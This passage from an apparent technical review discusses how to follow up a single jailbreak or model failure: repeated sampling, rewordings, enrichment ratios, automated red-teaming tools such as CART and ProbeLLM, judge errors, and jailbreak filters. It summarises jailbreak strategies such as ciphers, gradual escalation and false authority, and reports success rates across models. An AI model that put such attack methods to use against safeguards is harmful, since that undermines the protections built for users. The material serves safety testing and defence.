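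Suppose the index prompt fails 2% of the time, and a tester sends 20 rewordings once each. If each rewording also fails 2% of the time, the tester has a 33% chance of seeing at least one failure and might report a new jailbreak, although sending the original 20 more times would have given the same chance. There is a 67% chance that none of the rewordings fails, in which case the tester may wrongly conclude that the weakness depends on the original's exact words. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that a single run can only return a failure rate of 0 or 1. The tester therefore has to send the index prompt repeatedly, under the same settings, to know what the rewording has changed.

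Running the published prompt on Qwen 3 another 1,000 times would produce about 310 violations, and 1,000 runs on rewordings of similar length would produce roughly as many. The rewordings show that the weakness persists when the wording changes, but neither count measures how many distinct failures there are.

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared rewording a prompt with simply repeating it. They wrote 370 harmful requests in four other forms: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. Five commercial and open models answered every form at temperature 0, the least random setting. Two of the models also received each original request five times. The wording of their replies often changed, but the judge's verdict never did, so repetition exposed no new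 failures in 370 requests. Rewording exposed new failures for 6.2% and 9.2% of the requests in those two models, and for 5.4% to 13.0% across all five. In this experiment, the new failures therefore came from the wording and not from chance.

Other developers can't assume that their noise will also be zero. Larsen found that 5 to 12% of prompts changed category across five random seeds at temperature 0, and 13 to 24% did at the highest temperature. Larsen's models were smaller, and the judge had three categories instead of two, which gives a prompt more ways to change category. The judge caused some of the changes, including at least 9 of one model's 81 changes at temperature 0. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an average failure rate of about 5.5% over repeated runs at the same setting, but this average doesn't separate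 prompts that fail occasionally from prompts that always fail.

Testers need to sample more replies per prompt at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply gave the same result as many samples 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% of the time at the highest setting. Larsen recommends one reply per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more above that.

The number of tries per prompt also changes the enrichment ratio, even when ring and random prompts get the same number. Suppose ring prompts fail on 30% of tries and random prompts on 1%. With one try each, the ratio is 30. With ten tries, 97% of ring prompts and 10% of random prompts fail at least once, so the ratio drops to about 10. With 100 tries, nearly all ring prompts and 63% of random prompts fail at least once, and the ratio is 1.6. A published ratio is therefore hard to interpret without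 the number of tries.

### Ring rates with a background to compare them to

The studies of the trading scenario include no random prompts, so they can't yield an enrichment ratio. Two other experiments have enough published counts to calculate one.

The first is the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which GPT-4o-mini gave unsafe answers to 28 of the 370 original requests. When the requests were translated into Chinese, 24 more got unsafe answers and two of the 28 got safe ones. If we treat each of the 28 as an index failure and its translation as the ring, the ring rate is 26 in 28, or 93%. Of all 370 translations, 13.5% failed, so the enrichment ratio is about 7. This was the only one of 20 combinations of model and rewording in which the failure rate rose by a statistically significant amount, but failures overlapped in the other combinations too. Depending on the model, 12 to 28% of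 requests failed in at least one of their five forms, compared with the 26 to 58% expected if the forms had failed independently.

The second comes from Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. Here a failure is a wrong answer to a reworded multiple-choice question that the model answers correctly in its original wording, so it is an error of competence, not safety. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on six rewrites of each of 399 such questions, and 193 of the 2,394 rewrites (8.1%) failed. Each failure has five neighbours, the other rewrites of the same question, for a total of 965. They counted 625 pairs in which one rewrite of a question failed and another succeeded, so the neighbour must also have failed in the remaining 340 cases. This gives a ring rate of 35% and an enrichment ratio of about 4.4.

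Both ratios are well above 1, so a tester who knows of one failure can expect more among its rewordings. The background rate in each case comes from similar test questions. The ratio for a jailbreak would be far higher if the background were ordinary traffic. An AI-assisted check of Hu and colleagues' rewrites rejected three of the six types because they might change the task, but the failure rate among the rewrites that passed was about the same.

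It is less clear how much knowing about one failure helps testers find others. Some questions are harder than others, and Hu and colleagues could predict failures fairly well from how strongly the model favoured the right answer to the original question. A tester could look for borderline questions, where the model only weakly favours the right answer, without having seen any failures. And when GPT-4o-mini answers the same harmful request in English and in Chinese, most developers would count that as a single weakness.

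Average failure rates can hide these differences between similar prompts. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 prompts with paraphrases in a test of whom or what a model would protect first, and found no reliable shift in four models. The failure rates of the models Zhou and colleagues tested also changed little between forms, because some requests became unsafe while others became safe. Most of the six combinations with a significant change had a lower failure rate than the original wording. The same happens with harmless requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes 10,000 prompts in groups of close paraphrases, where models refuse one version and accept another even though the overall refusal rate does not show this.

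### A search that found failures but no rule

Hu and colleagues also searched for new failures, starting from 241 questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly and that had not been used in the earlier work. A generator wrote natural rewrites of these questions, and an automatic check removed those that changed the meaning or hinted at the answer. They then ranked the remaining rewrites by a risk score that combined the model's initial preference for the right answer, how much the rewrite changed the model's internal state, and how much that change grew between two late layers.

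The search kept four rewrites per question, generated new rewrites from those four, and selected again, for three rounds. Nobody looked at the model's answers to the rewrites until the search was over.

| Group | Rewrites | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk comparison | 482 | 12 | 2.49% |
| First selection | 964 | 121 | 12.55% |
| After round 1 | 964 | 151 | 15.66% |
| After round 2 | 964 | 174 | 18.05% |
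| After round 3 | 964 | 193 | 20.02% |

The final selection failed 8.04 times as often as the comparison group, which consisted of two rewrites per question that were low-risk according to the score. The ratio would almost certainly have been smaller against random rewrites, because it compares the top of a ranking with the bottom. The earlier rewrites, which had an 8.1% failure rate, are a rough substitute for random ones. The final selection failed about 2.5 times as often as they did, although the questions and the rewriting methods were different.

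The three rounds of rewriting near promising candidates raised the failure rate from 12.55% to 20.02%, a factor of 1.6. The last round added little, and its gain could be due to chance. The overall increase is the most relevant part of the result for follow-up testing, although the search started from rewrites with a high predicted risk rather than known failures.

The experiment is more useful as evidence about where failures lie than as a way to find them, because the search would not have saved a developer much computing time. It scored 25,691 rewrites to select the final 964, and each score required running the model through most of its layers. Letting the model finish and reading its answer to every rewrite would have taken only slightly more computation and would have found all the failures among them.

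Hu and colleagues also looked for a new family of rewrites, a type of change that causes failures across many questions. Before they saw the answers, they sorted the search's rewrites into 12 groups by the kind of change involved. No group gave them a rule they could apply to new questions, and the most overrepresented group was only about 1.08 times as common as expected. They acknowledge that their generator or grouping method may have missed a family that exists.

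Such failures can be narrow. In another experiment, they tested a separate set of rewritten questions with the answer options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused an error in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. A developer who found one of these failures could expect others on the same question, but would have learned little about which other questions to test. Jailbreaks may be different, since some techniques work on many topics.

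### When small changes break many prompts

Testing near a known failure has an advantage only if prompts elsewhere are harder to break. An older experiment, *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024), gave some reason to doubt that they are. It tested 17 models on 25 randomly altered copies of each of 450 harmful requests, made for example by changing, adding or deleting about 5% of the characters. The share of requests that the models answered rose by as much as 11 to 21 percentage points in the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families, which were all safety-trained.

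These were ordinary test requests, with no known jailbreak nearby. If random typing errors can cause failures on up to a fifth of such requests, many of the failures they cause around a known jailbreak will have nothing to do with that jailbreak. The tester therefore has to alter the random prompts in the same way. Suppose altered copies in the ring fail 25% of the time and unaltered random prompts fail 5% of the time. The enrichment ratio appears to be 5. But if altered random prompts fail 20% of the time, the ratio is really 1.25, and starting from the known jailbreak helped only a little.

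The experiment doesn't show how large this effect is today, because its models are more than two years old and it compared 25 altered copies with a single reply to the original. That comparison is reasonable at temperature 0, where repetition adds little. At higher temperatures, Vega and colleagues found that the random changes only sometimes did better than repeated sampling. Later experiments found smaller effects. Zhou and colleagues' rewordings newly exposed failures on 5.4% to 13.0% of requests, and Claude Sonnet 4 had no failures on the 200 versions of the trading scenario. But those experiments used fewer or different changes, so they don't prove that newer models are more robust.

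### Different requests that resemble a failing one

Follow-up tests can also go beyond rewordings of the failing prompt to other requests with a similar meaning. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared this approach with random selection at an equal budget, which few other studies have done. They sent 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a publicly available safety test, to two small models, five times each. They then asked which of the prompts that had not failed would fail if sent 150 times.

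Of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen 2.5 7B handled safely in all five tries of the short run, 790 (16.0%) failed at least once in the longer run. For Gemma 3n E4B, 214 of 5,610 did (3.8%). The share of unsafe replies was nearly the same in both runs, at about 7.5% for Qwen and 0.6% for Gemma. Five tries were enough to estimate how often each model failed overall, but they missed about half of Qwen's failing prompts and most of Gemma's.

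One ranking scored each clean prompt only by its average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed, excluding any that expressed the same intent. Retesting the top tenth of clean prompts in this ranking found 2.40 times as many hidden failures as retesting a random tenth for Qwen (about 190 instead of 79) and 1.68 times as many for Gemma (about 36 instead of 21). A model trained on the prompts' wording and meaning did slightly better, finding 2.54 times as many as random selection for Qwen and 1.87 times as many for Gemma.

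These ratios are lower than the 4.4 and 7 for rewordings of the same question or request, as one would expect if failures become less common as prompts become less similar to the known failing prompt. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the models, tasks and kinds of failure all differ.

Judge errors could account for some of the hidden failures. The judge agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of replies. Each prompt had 150 replies, so if the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 3,900, and these errors fell evenly across prompts, they would produce all of Gemma's 3.8%. Evenly spread errors would not explain why the ranking worked, but errors concentrated on borderline topics might.

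For Gemma, the simpler rule of retesting the longest prompts first did almost as well as retesting those most similar to known failures. It found 1.64 times as many hidden failures as random selection, compared with 1.68 times for similarity. For Qwen, the length rule found only 0.82 times as many as random selection, so similarity to a known failure provided information that length did not.

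## Red-teaming experiments that start from earlier failures

Broadwater and Broadwater chose their follow-up tests from a fixed list of prompts. In automated red-teaming, a language model writes new tests, and testers can use earlier failures to guide what it writes next. Several experiments have compared searches guided by earlier failures with searches that use them less or not at all. These experiments are among the most direct comparisons available, but few include a truly random comparison group. They also start from public test sets or failures found during the search rather than from real incidents.

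### Earlier failures as examples for the test writer

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, looked for offensive replies from a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the test questions, and a smaller version of it, trained to recognise offensive text, classified the replies. In the first stage, the prompt for writing questions was only the opening of a list of questions to ask someone. Gopher wrote 500,000 different questions, and 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

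In the second stage, Perez and colleagues added five of those questions to the generator's prompt as examples. They picked each one with probability proportional to *e*^(10*r*), where *r* is the judge's estimate of the chance that the reply was offensive. A question with *r* = 1 was about 22,000 times as likely to become an example as one with *r* = 0. If most scores were close to 0 or 1, nearly all the examples were earlier failures.

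The new questions drew offensive replies more often than the first set and were about as varied. This is good evidence that using earlier failures as examples can help, because the target, the generator and the judge all stayed the same. The size of the gain is less clear, since the main results show it in a chart without a percentage. They also don't include a comparison with five randomly picked examples, so part of the gain might come from having examples at all.

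The comparison also leaves out the half a million tests that Perez and colleagues ran in the first stage to collect their failures. A developer who follows up on one report has only a single failure to use as an example.

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, had people and a language model search for failures together. Their tool, AdaTest, prompts GPT-3 with about seven existing tests on a topic. Tests that failed or came closest to failing tend to go at the end of the prompt, where they influence the output most. GPT-3 then writes between 25 and 150 new tests. The tool runs them on the target model, and the user reviews only the few with the worst results. Tests the user accepts can become examples in the next round.

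Users in the main experiment began with four tests that the model had passed, so they had no known failure to start from. They used near-failures to guide their search. One user collected a series of negative restaurant comments, and a classifier's confidence that each comment was positive rose over the series from 0 to 0.28, 0.6 and finally 0.94.

Ten specialists tested a commercial sentiment classifier and a text-completion model, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an older tool in which people write tests from templates. Ribeiro and Lundberg removed near-duplicates before counting. In a second experiment, 24 people with no technical background found about ten times as many failures with AdaTest as when they typed the tests themselves. But they all used AdaTest second on each topic, and Ribeiro and Lundberg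 estimate that practice could account for a factor of up to 2.5, which would leave a factor of about four.

Both ratios measure people's time. GPT-3 can produce a hundred tests while a person writes a few, so AdaTest could find more failures per minute even if its tests failed no more often than others. Ribeiro and Lundberg attribute the second result to both automatic generation and gradually building on failed tests. To separate these two effects, we would need a version of AdaTest whose suggestions ignored earlier results.

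AdaTest provides better evidence on checking a fix. A classifier had wrongly labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After it was trained on those statements, it began to label clearly negative ones as neutral, and another round of tests on the same topic exposed the new error. Repairs based on one round of testing tended to cause errors on other topics, but repairs based on several rounds rarely did. A developer who retests only the original failure would miss these errors.

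A set of tests built for Microsoft's sentiment classifier also immediately exposed failures in Google's classifier on most topics. Google's classifier passed all the tests on immigration, but one round of new test suggestions found failures there too.

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, built a similar tool for images, because vision models often fail on whole groups of similar pictures, such as those of rare objects. A user describes a group in words, and the tool retrieves matching images from a large public collection. The description is the stated rule for the ring, and the tests are existing images rather than generated ones.

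### Local and broad search under one budget

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from benchmark questions that the target model got wrong, then searches both locally and broadly. The local step changes names or details in an earlier question to make a close variant. The broad step generates a question on a topic unlike those already covered. In both steps, a failure is a wrong answer to a question with a known solution, so this again tests competence rather than safety.

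At each point the tool calculates a score for every option *v* and takes the highest:

score(*v*) = *p*(*v*) + *β* √(ln *N* / *n*(*v*))

Here *p*(*v*) is the share of tests from that option that failed, *n*(*v*) is the number of tests from that option, and *N* is the total across all options. The second term is a bonus for options with few tests, and *β* sets its size. Suppose 30 of 40 local tests and 10 of 20 broad tests have failed. With *β* = 1, the scores are 1.07 and 0.95, so the next test is local. With *β* = 2, they are 1.39 and 1.40, so the next test is broad. The tool uses the same rule to decide which earlier question to build on.

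Huang and colleagues allowed 100 tests for each of five benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the share of wrong answers with the results of two earlier tools:

| Benchmark | ProbeLLM | AutoDetect | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 75% | 45% | 35% |
| MBPP (programming) | 90% | 46% | 38% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 86% | 67% | 46% |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 71% | 38% | 44% |
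| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 78% | 56% | 40% |

ProbeLLM had the highest rate every time, but neither of the other two tools is a random control. PAIR keeps rewriting a single question until the model fails, and Huang and colleagues include it only as a reference point. The three tools also differ in much more than the local step. For example, ProbeLLM's generator can search the web and run code, which may help it write harder questions.

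The main results don't include a run with only the broad step and the same 100 tests, which would show how much the local step adds. Across 12 models and five benchmarks, a little under half of the tests were local on average. The selection rule favours whichever step produces more failures, so if close variants had failed much more often than questions on new topics, most of the tests would have been local, unless *β* was large.

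Two sets of results for GPT-4o-mini allow a rough comparison. On the four benchmarks they share, the error rate was 65.5% in the set where local tests made up 54% of the total, and 62.5% in the set where they made up 80%. Other settings may also have differed between the two sets. Across all models and benchmarks, Huang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the share of local tests and the error rate.

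When error rates are high, local search can't have much of an advantage. If broad tests find failures 60% of the time, a local search that found one in every test would have an enrichment ratio of only 1.67. The same local search could be far more valuable when failures are rare, so these results may not carry over to jailbreaks of well-protected models.

Building on earlier questions seems to help somewhat. On four of the five benchmarks, the error rate rose with search depth, the number of steps between a new question and the starting point. The local step also uses fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process), about 3,900 per test compared with 4,800 for the broad step. Comparing equal numbers of tests would therefore slightly understate what local search can find with the same number of tokens.

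### Adaptive search against stored prompts

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences for safety tests. In its system, one model (the Challenger) writes a test, another (the Target) answers it, and a third judges the answer. The system first tries each of 12 risk categories, then favours those that have produced failures. For a category with *f* failures in *n* tests, it draws a random number from a Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1) distribution, and the category with the highest draw usually gets the next test. The average draw is 0.58 for a category with six failures in ten tests and 0.08 for one with no failures in ten. An untested category averages 0.5, so it still has a good chance of being chosen.

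The comparison arm sends stored prompts from public test sets and risk catalogues to the Target without changing them. The adaptive search had a higher failure rate than this baseline for every Target that had one, in all three collections of prompts. The most detailed figures are for Kimi K2.6 as the Target, with seven models taking turns as Challenger and as judge. The failure rate in these 49 runs ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, compared with 0% to 5.5% for the stored prompts.

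Stored prompts are a poor substitute for random testing. This collection had only 76 cases, so 5.5% is about four failures. Developers may also have trained their models on well-known test prompts, which would lower the failure rate compared with fresh prompts. A random sample of traffic could have a higher or lower failure rate than either arm.

The budgets differed as well:

| Collection | Stored cases | Adaptive tests in each main run |
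|---|---|---|
| Threat catalogues and curated risks | 76 | 1,000 |
| Jailbreak and harmful-request benchmarks | 760 | 1,000 |
| Tests of tool-using agents | 3,254 | 3,200 |

Failure rates adjust for the number of tests, but a longer run gives an adaptive search more time to concentrate on weak categories. Each adaptive test also needs about three model calls, compared with two for a stored prompt.

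More importantly, the adaptive arm differs from the stored prompts in several ways. The Challenger rewrites the test, applies a strategy such as false authority or time pressure, and sees the results of earlier tests. The 49 runs suggest that the quality of the writing matters a great deal. The average failure rate was 57.8% with GPT-5.5 as Challenger and 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, under the same rule for choosing categories. The choice of Challenger accounted for 73.9% of the variation between runs, the choice of judge for 5.6%, and particular pairings for the rest.

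A developer might therefore gain more from a better test writer than from a better rule about where to look. Testers could check this by having the same Challenger rewrite randomly chosen stored prompts without seeing any results. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show how much any one component contributed, and they suggest a comparison with randomly expanded test sets at matched budgets.

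The adaptive search did not always do better, either. For the benchmark collection, Zhang and colleagues also give average risk scores, which combine how often and how badly a model failed. Three capabilities have scores from both methods for all seven Targets, and the adaptive search had the lower score in 8 of those 21 comparisons. For example, Kimi K2.6's score for following instructions was 0.17 in the adaptive search and 0.52 with stored prompts. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of tests behind each score.

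### Spreading tests across kinds of failure

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) includes a real random arm, but it measures how well a sample describes a model's weaknesses, not how many failures it finds. Saban started with 18 models' results on 2,664 tasks from six public benchmarks, kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model had failed, and sorted them into 25 categories, mainly by which models had failed them.

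For each model in turn, he rebuilt the categories from the other 17 models' results. He then tested how well a small sample of tasks could rank the categories from the held-out model's weakest to its strongest. One sampling method took at least three tasks from each category where the budget allowed, and chose the rest in proportion to category size. The other methods ignored the categories. The scores below are Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

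| Sampling method | 10 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By failure category | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Balanced across benchmarks | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Balanced across difficulty levels | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Most informative under a statistical model of difficulty | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

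With 50 tasks, sampling by category ordered about 90% of category pairs correctly, compared with 67% for random sampling. The advantage nearly disappeared by 500 tasks, where the uncertainty method gave a perfect ranking. The category method's score also fell between 50 and 100 tasks. Both figures have a margin of error of more than 0.1, so the high score at 50 may partly be luck.

Sampling by category worked well because it spread the tests out. The random samples mostly landed in the largest categories and left others untested. A follow-up search around one failure would leave even more untested, since all its tests could fall in a single category. Saban's result therefore supports using past failures to plan broad coverage, particularly when the budget is small, but it provides no evidence that testing near one failure finds more failures.

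Tasks in the same category often looked very different. About 87% of the categories included tasks from at least two benchmarks, and some grouped general-knowledge questions with programming tasks. If such failures share a cause, a ring of tests based on similar wording would miss many of them. But all the leading models failed two-thirds of the tasks, so some categories may just group hard tasks together. Saban showed that the grouping was much stronger than chance, but differences in the tasks' overall difficulty would also produce that result.

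Past failures also helped predict which categories a new model would fail. Saban measured this with the AUC, which is the probability that a prediction ranks a category the model fails above one it passes. Predictions based on the majority of other models had an AUC of 0.74, and those based on the most similar model had an AUC of 0.88. Much of the predictive power therefore comes from some categories being harder for models in general, but similarity between particular models adds to it.

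### Many failures or many copies of one

A search that concentrates on what worked before often keeps finding the same failure. Perez and colleagues saw this when they trained their question generator on questions that had caused failures, instead of showing it those questions as examples. The trained generator drew about as many offensive replies as the version given examples, but its questions were less varied.

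They then trained the generator with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply it drew from the chatbot. A penalty limited how far its behaviour could drift from the original. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply, about 11 times the original rate. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the generator had settled on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

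In 1,000 such questions, about 220 would not contain the word. If those caused failures at the original 3.7% rate, they would expose about eight, compared with about 37 from 1,000 of the untrained generator's questions. The trained generator would then have found far more failures in total but far fewer that were unrelated to its most common question. The 220 may have caused failures more often than that, but the example shows how failures could increase elevenfold without an increase in distinct failures.

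None of the main methods was best at both yield and variety. The first-stage questions were the most varied but the least productive, while the weakly restrained generator's questions were the least varied but the most productive. With a stronger penalty, reinforcement learning roughly matched paid human testers on both measures. Perez and colleagues measured variety mainly by overlap in the questions' wording, which doesn't show whether two differently worded questions expose failures with the same cause.

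Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent repetition by requiring each new test to differ from recent ones in features such as language, format or the user's role. This helps show how widely a weakness applies, but a weakness that appears in ten languages is still one distinct failure if a single repair would fix it. In the agent tests, the registration of malicious tools was the category with the most tests and the most failures.

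In one run of 99 tests, testing quickly concentrated on two of the twelve categories. The first 12 tests covered each category once and found no failures. Of the remaining 87, 58 went to the two weakest categories, compared with about 15 under an even split. This is efficient for understanding those weaknesses, but it left only 29 tests for the other ten categories.

With GPT-5.5 as Challenger, the average failure rate was 57.7% after 225 tests and 57.8% after 285. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that the estimate is stable, but a search that kept finding the same failure would look just as stable.

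Huang and colleagues propose a measure that limits how much repeated failures count. If a search finds *n*ₖ failures of kind *k*, its score is the sum of min(*n*ₖ, *m*) over all kinds, where *m* is the most failures that can count for any one kind. Suppose search A finds 400 failures, of which 390 share one cause and the other ten each have their own. Search B finds 37 failures with 25 causes, none of which produces more than five. If *m* is 1, A scores 11 and B scores 25. If *m* is 5, A scores 15 and B scores 37. A scores higher than B only if *m* is above 27. A developer who wants to find new problems should set *m* low, while one who needs several examples to locate a cause could set it higher.

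To apply this measure, testers have to decide which failures are of the same kind. Huang and colleagues grouped failures automatically by the similarity of the questions and the errors. For four models, the failures found by ProbeLLM formed between 10 and 19 groups, while failures on the original benchmarks formed between two and six. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ProbeLLM failures formed 19 groups and the benchmark failures formed four, although each set had about 240 grouped failures.

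This suggests that ProbeLLM finds more varied failures, but the method of counting may exaggerate the difference. The local step produces several variants of one question, and the counting method groups failures that are densely clustered, so the search can create some of the groups by producing those variants. A more convincing test would be to repair the failures in one group and see whether those in the other groups disappear too.

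Huang and colleagues trained models on the failures they had found. Accuracy on difficult questions improved until the training set reached 150 to 200 examples, then fell slightly. They suspect the larger sets contained too many similar failures. If so, adding similar failures can be of little use even for fixing a model.

### When the judge's mistakes steer the search

An adaptive search uses the judge's verdicts to decide where to test next, so it can amplify the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 10% of replies in one of 12 equal categories. Random testing would show a failure rate of 0.8%. An adaptive search that put two-thirds of its tests in that category would show 6.7%. The enrichment ratio would appear to be eight, even though there were no real failures. If the judge instead misses real failures in a category, the search will move away from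 it.

The risk is greater when the judge and the generator are versions of the same model. In their experiment, Perez and colleagues based the generator, target and judge on Gopher. They warn that biases from training data limit both the generator and the judge. If Gopher had a blind spot for some kinds of offence, the generator might rarely write questions about them and the judge might miss the offensive replies.

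GPT-5.2 both wrote ProbeLLM's questions and judged the answers in the main experiments. People who checked a sample agreed with all of its verdicts but found that about 6% of the questions had a wrong reference answer. A target model that answered such a question correctly would be marked wrong. This could account for up to six percentage points of DeepSeek-V3.2's 36% error rate on the MMLU questions.

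Zhang and colleagues had six other models review 282 verdicts from a run in which Kimi K2.6 was Challenger, Target and judge. The reviewers agreed with 98.9% of the pass-or-fail decisions. The failure rate for that combination of roles was about 17.5%, so a reviewer that passed every reply would have agreed with roughly 82%. But the reviewers were all language models and could share a mistake. Zhang and colleagues recommend human review before anyone makes absolute claims about safety.

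Agreement between models can be particularly misleading when an agent takes actions. Saban compared a model judge's verdicts on 630 transcripts of attacks on AI agents with records of whether the agents' code had contacted the network. For one class of attack, the success rate based on the judge's verdicts differed from the rate based on the records by between 73 and 100 percentage points. A search that relied on that judge would have revealed almost nothing about where the agents failed. Where a test environment can record what an agent did, those records are a better basis for follow-up than a judge's reading of the transcript.

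### Choosing a ring on old data and measuring it on new data

Even with a perfect judge, a ring will look worse than it is if testers choose it for its high failure rate and then report that same rate. Wang and Chen (2026) avoided this problem in *Where RL Breaks*, an experiment on mathematical reasoning. They searched a model's training attempts for short phrases that often appeared in failed solutions, then measured the success rate of attempts containing those phrases at later training steps, which they had not used to choose the phrases.

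The precaution matters because they had so many phrases to choose from. Suppose 1,000 phrases each appear in 20 attempts, and none is related to failure. If the overall success rate is 44%, we would still expect about one phrase to have two or fewer successes, a rate of at most 10%. Someone who reported only that phrase would seem to have found a strong sign of failure, but its success rate would return to about 44% in later attempts.

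The selected phrases appeared in about 7% of the later attempts by OLMo2-1B, a small open model trained on school mathematics problems. Those attempts succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. Many of the phrases expressed doubt, for example by suggesting another check of the work.

The enrichment ratio is nevertheless small. Attempts with the phrases failed 76% of the time and the rest 56%, so the ratio is about 1.4, or 1.3 if the background includes all attempts. A tester who looked only at attempts with the phrases would find about a third more failures than one who picked attempts at random. Wang and Chen also point out that the phrases are signs of trouble and do not cause it, so removing them from the model's output would not necessarily make the output more accurate.

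The same experiment tested whether such failures are a good starting point for repair. Wang and Chen retrieved 35 million tokens of text containing the phrases, trained the base model further on that text, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. As a control, they did the same with an equal amount of text retrieved using neutral phrases. The text chosen from failures gave better results than the control in 10 of 11 settings, including a gain of 2.0 percentage points on school mathematics in one setting. Most settings had only one training run, and repeated runs varied by about one point, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

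## From one jailbreak to its variants and to other models

A jailbreak report usually contains one working example. The technique behind it may work for many other requests, and the same prompt may work on other companies' models. Researchers have tested both possibilities, though mostly to build filters or to compare how well models resist attack. Several published enough counts to roughly estimate what follow-up tests would find.

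### Blocking a family after one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked in *Rapid Response* whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one of them. They used six published attack strategies, such as writing a request in a cipher or leading a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic. From one successful example of each strategy, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations that made other harmful requests. The researchers then trained a filter on these imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts. The filter checks each prompt before it reaches the chatbot.

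They then measured the attack success rate, the share of attacks that still drew a harmful reply. The average rate across three chatbots fell by a factor of more than 240 for attacks built in the same way as the examples. It fell by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions of the same six strategies, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, but that figure doesn't cover new strategies. The filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

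Much of the filter's protection came from the imitations. With a filter trained only on the original examples, repeated many times, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time on average. Training on the full set of imitations cut this to about 1.3%, so the imitations must have had a good deal in common with the attacks in the test.

But this evidence is about blocking a family of jailbreaks rather than finding its unknown members. The training set had about 6,000 jailbreaks, or 1,000 for each strategy, so Peng and colleagues apparently kept the imitations whether or not they worked. They acknowledge that many strayed from the original attack or the intended request. A failed imitation can still help a filter recognise a strategy, but in follow-up testing it would count as a test that found no failure. To measure a ring rate, they would have had to send the imitations to the unfiltered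 chatbots and count the harmful replies.

Later work on filters leaves the same gap. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor runs in production. Staff document each new technique with at least 30 examples, one AI agent applies the technique to other requests, and a second agent screens the results. Sangfor also looks for harmful topics that the filter wasn't trained on by picking out conversations that look less familiar than 99% of the filter's training data. Tests near known failures would probably miss these conversations.

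*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) shows why developers keep updating such filters. An existing filter blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts but a much smaller share of the 300 versions of those prompts that used three unfamiliar jailbreak methods.

### How far a technique carries to other requests

To estimate what a tester would find, we need success rates for whole techniques, measured without a new filter. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) tested 24 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful prompts, using Vicuna 13B, an older open model that is easy to jailbreak. Ten types each worked on about two-thirds of the prompts or more, two worked on 26% and 33%, and the other 12 each worked on fewer than 20%.

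Suppose a developer picks one of these successes at random as the index failure and applies the same type of jailbreak to the other prompts. The pick is more likely to come from a type that succeeds often, so the expected ring rate is between 66% and 77%. The background rate across all 24 types is between 36% and 45%. These are ranges because the exact rates of the weakest types are unknown. The enrichment ratio is only about 1.5 to 2.2 because so many of the other jailbreaks work too.

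The technique matters more on models that are harder to break. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, built a set of 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and tested it on five open models:

| Model | Success rate of the median method | Success rate of the best method | Best divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 4% | 35% | About 9 |
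| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 40% | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 14% | 7 |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | Over 90% | Over 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | Over 60% | Over 6 |

These ratios are higher than a developer should expect. They compare the best method with the median, but a reported jailbreak may use a weaker method, and a few strong methods can pull the average well above the median. But as with the rewordings of single prompts, the ratios would be far higher if the comparison were with ordinary traffic. Four different methods worked best across the five models, so testers can't simply reuse one model's list of strong techniques for another.

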